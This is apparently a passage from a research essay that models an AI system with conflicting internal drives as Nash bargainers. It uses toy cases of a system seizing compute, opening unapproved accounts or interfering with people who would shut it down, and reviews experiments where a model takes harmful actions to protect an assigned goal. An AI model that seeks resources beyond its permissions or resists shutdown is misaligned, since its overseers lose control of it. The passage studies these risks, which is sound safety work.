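The forecast concerns a hypothetical future system called Agent-3. Kokotajlo gives an 80 per cent chance that if-else compromises will feature prominently in its behaviour and a 40 per cent chance that weighted ones will. One colleague gives each kind a 90 per cent chance, and another gives each 80 per cent. The chances can add up to more than 100 per cent because a system could have both kinds of compromise. All three are guessing, and Kokotajlo says they are extremely uncertain.

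Neither kind of compromise involves live bargaining. A fixed weighted compromise works like the weighted sum described earlier, so the system acts as if it had a single goal and the fallback doesn't affect its choice.

In an if-else system, the context decides which drive is in control. Suppose the careful drive takes over on nights when a written rule covers the spare hours, the expansive drive takes over on the others, and the two kinds of night are equally common. The system then seizes resources on half the nights and returns the hours on the rest, which gives the drives averages of 8 and 4.5. Both would do better if the system acquired and shared every night, which would give them 10 and 6, but no part of the system searches for that deal. Kokotajlo gives a human example of the same failure, in which a person keeps their job and their activism so separate that they never think to ask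 activist friends for feedback on an advertising campaign at work.

Two recent experiments tested how language models handle conflicts between values. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave each of ten models 1,440 questions based on 12 pairs of opposing values, such as security and self-direction. Each model also completed a 40-item questionnaire about values in the abstract, for a total of 14,800 responses. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed a value, and its scores agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

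The models' priorities changed with the context. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher relative priority in concrete conflicts than on the questionnaire, and nine gave power and conformity lower relative priority. Zhang and colleagues also assigned the models roles. In a dispute over government surveillance, for example, a model might argue as a security official, as a civil-rights activist or with no role. They compared each model's scores for ten values. In 93 of these 100 cases, the score was highest when the role favoured the value, lower with no role, and lowest when the role opposed it.

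This looks like an if-else compromise, but the prompts specified which side the models should take, so they may only have been following instructions. Some values also changed less than others when the questions framed them negatively. That is better evidence of a lasting drive, although it comes from what the models wrote rather than what they did.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found something closer to a weighted compromise. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, conflicts in which it had to either do something harmful to preserve an assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. They first had the model compare pairs of goals and pairs of harms, and used its answers to build a scale of importance for the goals and a scale of severity for the harms. The scales matched the model's answers for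 99 per cent of the pairs of goals and 98 per cent of the pairs of harms. A formula that simply added the effects of importance and severity explained over half of the variation in how the model resolved conflicts not used to fit the formula.

The model's behavior also depended on how a conflict was presented. A fictional background made the model more likely to refuse, but the conflicts mostly kept the same order from most to least risky. Harmful actions became more common when the model had to respond by using a software tool, and less common when it had to discover the facts for itself. In the simulated work environments, harmful actions were rare mostly because many runs ended with neither harm nor refusal. The model may not have discovered the conflict in these runs, so they are not necessarily deadlocks between drives.

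The same experiment can serve as a rough test of Nash bargaining, although Jaipersaud and Creager did not design it as one. Suppose one drive prefers keeping the goal to losing it by G units, and a careful drive considers the harmful action H units worse than refusing. If the fallback is refusal, the careful drive blocks the harmful action however important the goal is. If the fallback is a random draw between the drives, the chance of harm equals the first drive's chance of winning the draw, whatever G and H are. Neither prediction fits a model whose choices change with both the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm.

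A fallback that both drives consider worse than refusal could fit. If it is worse by a for the first drive and by b for the careful one, Nash's rule sets the chance of harm at

p = ½ × (b/H − a/G)

as long as this is between 0 and 1. The chance rises with the importance of the goal and falls with the severity of the harm, as in the experiment. But a weighted compromise with some randomness explains the same pattern without any fallback, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer the bargaining model.

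### Whether every drive has a use for resources

This premise usually rests on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as self-preservation, better technology and resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Ngo and colleagues add that training could produce a drive for resources directly, because many real-world tasks require acquiring resources and training would reward doing so.

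In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be valuable to have to the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, a machine that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time gathering resources first.

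Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. The agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the first, because the extra lotteries may include one it prefers and it can ignore the rest. Tarsney thinks this somewhat supports the claim that agents will seek resources, but calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" because few resources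 help with every possible goal.

The result may not apply when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as real choices usually do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are two positions and four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a sixth each.

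| Agent | Average utility if it rules one outcome out | Average utility if it makes one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The two drives could differ in the same way. A careful drive that mainly wants to avoid a few bad outcomes might value the ability to cancel jobs, while an expansive drive might value more accounts. Both would then want power, but they would want different resources and have less to share.

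Even if more resources would help with most goals, they might not help every drive in a system. If each drive had an independent 80 per cent chance of benefiting from resources, the chance that all of them benefit would be 51 per cent for three drives and 11 per cent for ten. But drives that come from the same training are unlikely to be independent, so the true figures could be much higher.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises another formal argument, a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem shows that keeping more options open is optimal under most ways of assigning rewards to the possible states of the world. Being switched off leaves a system with only one option, so under most assignments it does better to stay on. Thorstad imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can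 never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards would favour entering it. Developers could then keep such agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat those harmless states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

Thorstad argues that self-preservation may help with one goal and conflict with others, and the same applies to resources. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. In the bargaining model, this corresponds to a drive that loses from the acquisition itself, even if it could use the money.

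The careful drive's utility of 6 from shared acquisition could be such a mix of gains and losses. For example, the drive might start with the 8 it gets from the modest compromise, gain 5 from the extra backups, and lose 7 because the system opened accounts nobody had approved. If that loss were more than 9, acquisition would be worth less than 4 to the careful drive, and Nash bargaining could not select it from any baseline. A smaller loss leaves the outcome open. Thorstad treats scruples as part of how a single agent weighs its options, but in a divided agent, a drive with scruples may have to bargain with one that has none.

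Thorstad argues that to disempower humanity, agents would have to want power so much that they accepted catastrophic harm to get it. The claim that agents would want power that much is much stronger than Bostrom's thesis. The side jobs in the example don't show a desire for power anywhere near that strong.

### Whether the drives could share the proceeds

Tarsney's result about extra options assumes that the agent will make its own later choices using the same utility function. This isn't guaranteed for a single drive, because another drive may control how the system uses its new resources. In that case, the extra options can leave the first drive worse off.

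Shared acquisition therefore depends on a promise to spend part of the credit on backups, which is why the careful drive agrees to the side jobs. But once the system has earned the credit, the expansive drive would do better if the system spent all of it on more side jobs, which is the same as seizing resources alone. The careful drive would then get 0 instead of 6.

If both drives know that the promise would never hold, shared acquisition is no longer an option, and they can bargain only over the other three plans and lotteries among them.

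| Disagreement point | Chance of acquiring and sharing if the promise holds | Chance of seizing alone if it never holds |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo (3, 7) | 0% | 0% |
| Paralysis (1, 4) | 37.5% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship, even odds (8, 4.5) | 100% | 34% |
| Shutdown (0, 0) | 100% | 12.5% |

Without a reliable promise, the system is less likely to acquire resources under every baseline except the status quo, where the chance was already zero. But when it does acquire them, the careful drive gets its worst outcome. With shutdown as the baseline and no lotteries, a plan to acquire resources and share them still beats the compromise if the promise holds at least 72 per cent of the time.

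These figures assume that the drives foresee a broken promise, but two learned tendencies might not. The system could then choose shared acquisition because similar plans had worked well in training, and end up spending all the proceeds on the expansive drive's projects.

Some plans would reduce the need for trust. The system could make the backups first and then start the side jobs, or do both in small alternating steps. Training could also reward the system for carrying out the whole plan. If-else systems would have particular trouble, because the context that leads the system to acquire resources may be gone by the time it has to share them.

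### What the objecting drive falls back on

Even with reliable sharing, the careful drive values the modest compromise 2 units more than acquisition. Whether that preference prevails depends on the disagreement point. Although the careful drive disliked acquisition equally in each case, it could hold out when the fallback was routine work but gave way when the fallback was an even draw or a shutdown worth nothing to either drive.

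Tarsney similarly concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most single agents, unless they had to give up a great deal to seek it or their prospects without it were already very good. But a single agent compares power with the best alternative open to it. The careful drive has an excellent alternative in the modest compromise, worth 8, and can still lose the bargain because the system will not adopt the compromise without the expansive drive's agreement.

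The number of drives that want resources also matters. Suppose the system has three expansive drives, each with the same utilities and baseline as the original one, and the unweighted rule counts them separately.

| Disagreement point | Chance of acquisition with one expansive drive | With three |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0% | 18.75% |
| Paralysis | 37.5% | 100% |

When the status quo is the baseline, the careful drive now has to value routine work at 7.5 or more, instead of 6.5, to rule out acquisition. This is the best case for the resource-seeking argument, since instrumental convergence would make such agreement among drives common. But the effect disappears if the three drives together have the bargaining weight of a single drive.

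Even a good fallback protects the careful drive only against plans it recognises as bad. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a capable system that searches through many ways of making money will probably find some that it considers honest and we would not. In the spare-hours example, the system might find a plan for getting new accounts, and the careful drive might mistakenly rate that plan at 8. If the expansive drive rates it at 10, the plan beats the compromise even with routine work as the fallback.

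### Eckersley's conjecture

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) suggests that divided or uncertain objectives could make an AI system safer. He starts from proofs that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy several strong moral intuitions at once. He concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should sometimes treat two outcomes as impossible to compare, or assign a probability to each being better, instead of having a complete ranking of outcomes.

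Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disable or disempower others, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to do this in almost all cases. He reasons that an agent unsure of what is right is more likely to tolerate other agents, and he compares certainty in machines to the moral certainty behind totalitarian politics. He doesn't prove either conjecture.

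Applying this conjecture to drives requires further argument. Eckersley's agent may be unsure which ranking of outcomes is correct, whereas each drive has a definite ranking that conflicts with the others. The conjecture is also about disempowering others, which a system could avoid while still running side jobs for extra computing time.

The conjecture depends on what an agent does when its objectives conflict. Eckersley lists several possibilities, none of which he considers ideal. They include doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action.

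A fallback of doing nothing restrains the system only if the objecting drive prefers inaction to the proposed plan. Suppose the system acts only when both drives prefer the action to the fallback. If the fallback is routine work, the careful drive rejects shared acquisition. If the fallback is paralysis, both drives find shared acquisition and the compromise better than the fallback, so the rule permits either plan without determining which one the system follows.

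Asking for supervision could work much better. If the staff reliably answered by choosing the modest compromise, the fallback would be worth 6 and 8 to the two drives. Every other plan or lottery would be worse for at least one drive, so neither could gain by bargaining for anything else. But someone would have to be available to answer, which is far from certain for a system that runs overnight.

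Choosing at random gives the expansive drive a chance to seize everything, so the drive keeps the bargaining power it had under random dictatorship. Eckersley suggests drawing only from actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, which would help if it excluded seizing resources alone.

The conjecture's exception matters most when people shut down deadlocked systems. If several drives would lose a great deal from shutdown, the people who can switch the system off threaten a wide range of its objectives, and the conjecture no longer predicts that the system will leave them alone. A careful drive that would lose nothing from shutdown would not have this reason to interfere with them, but it would need enough influence over the settlement to stop the other drives from doing so.
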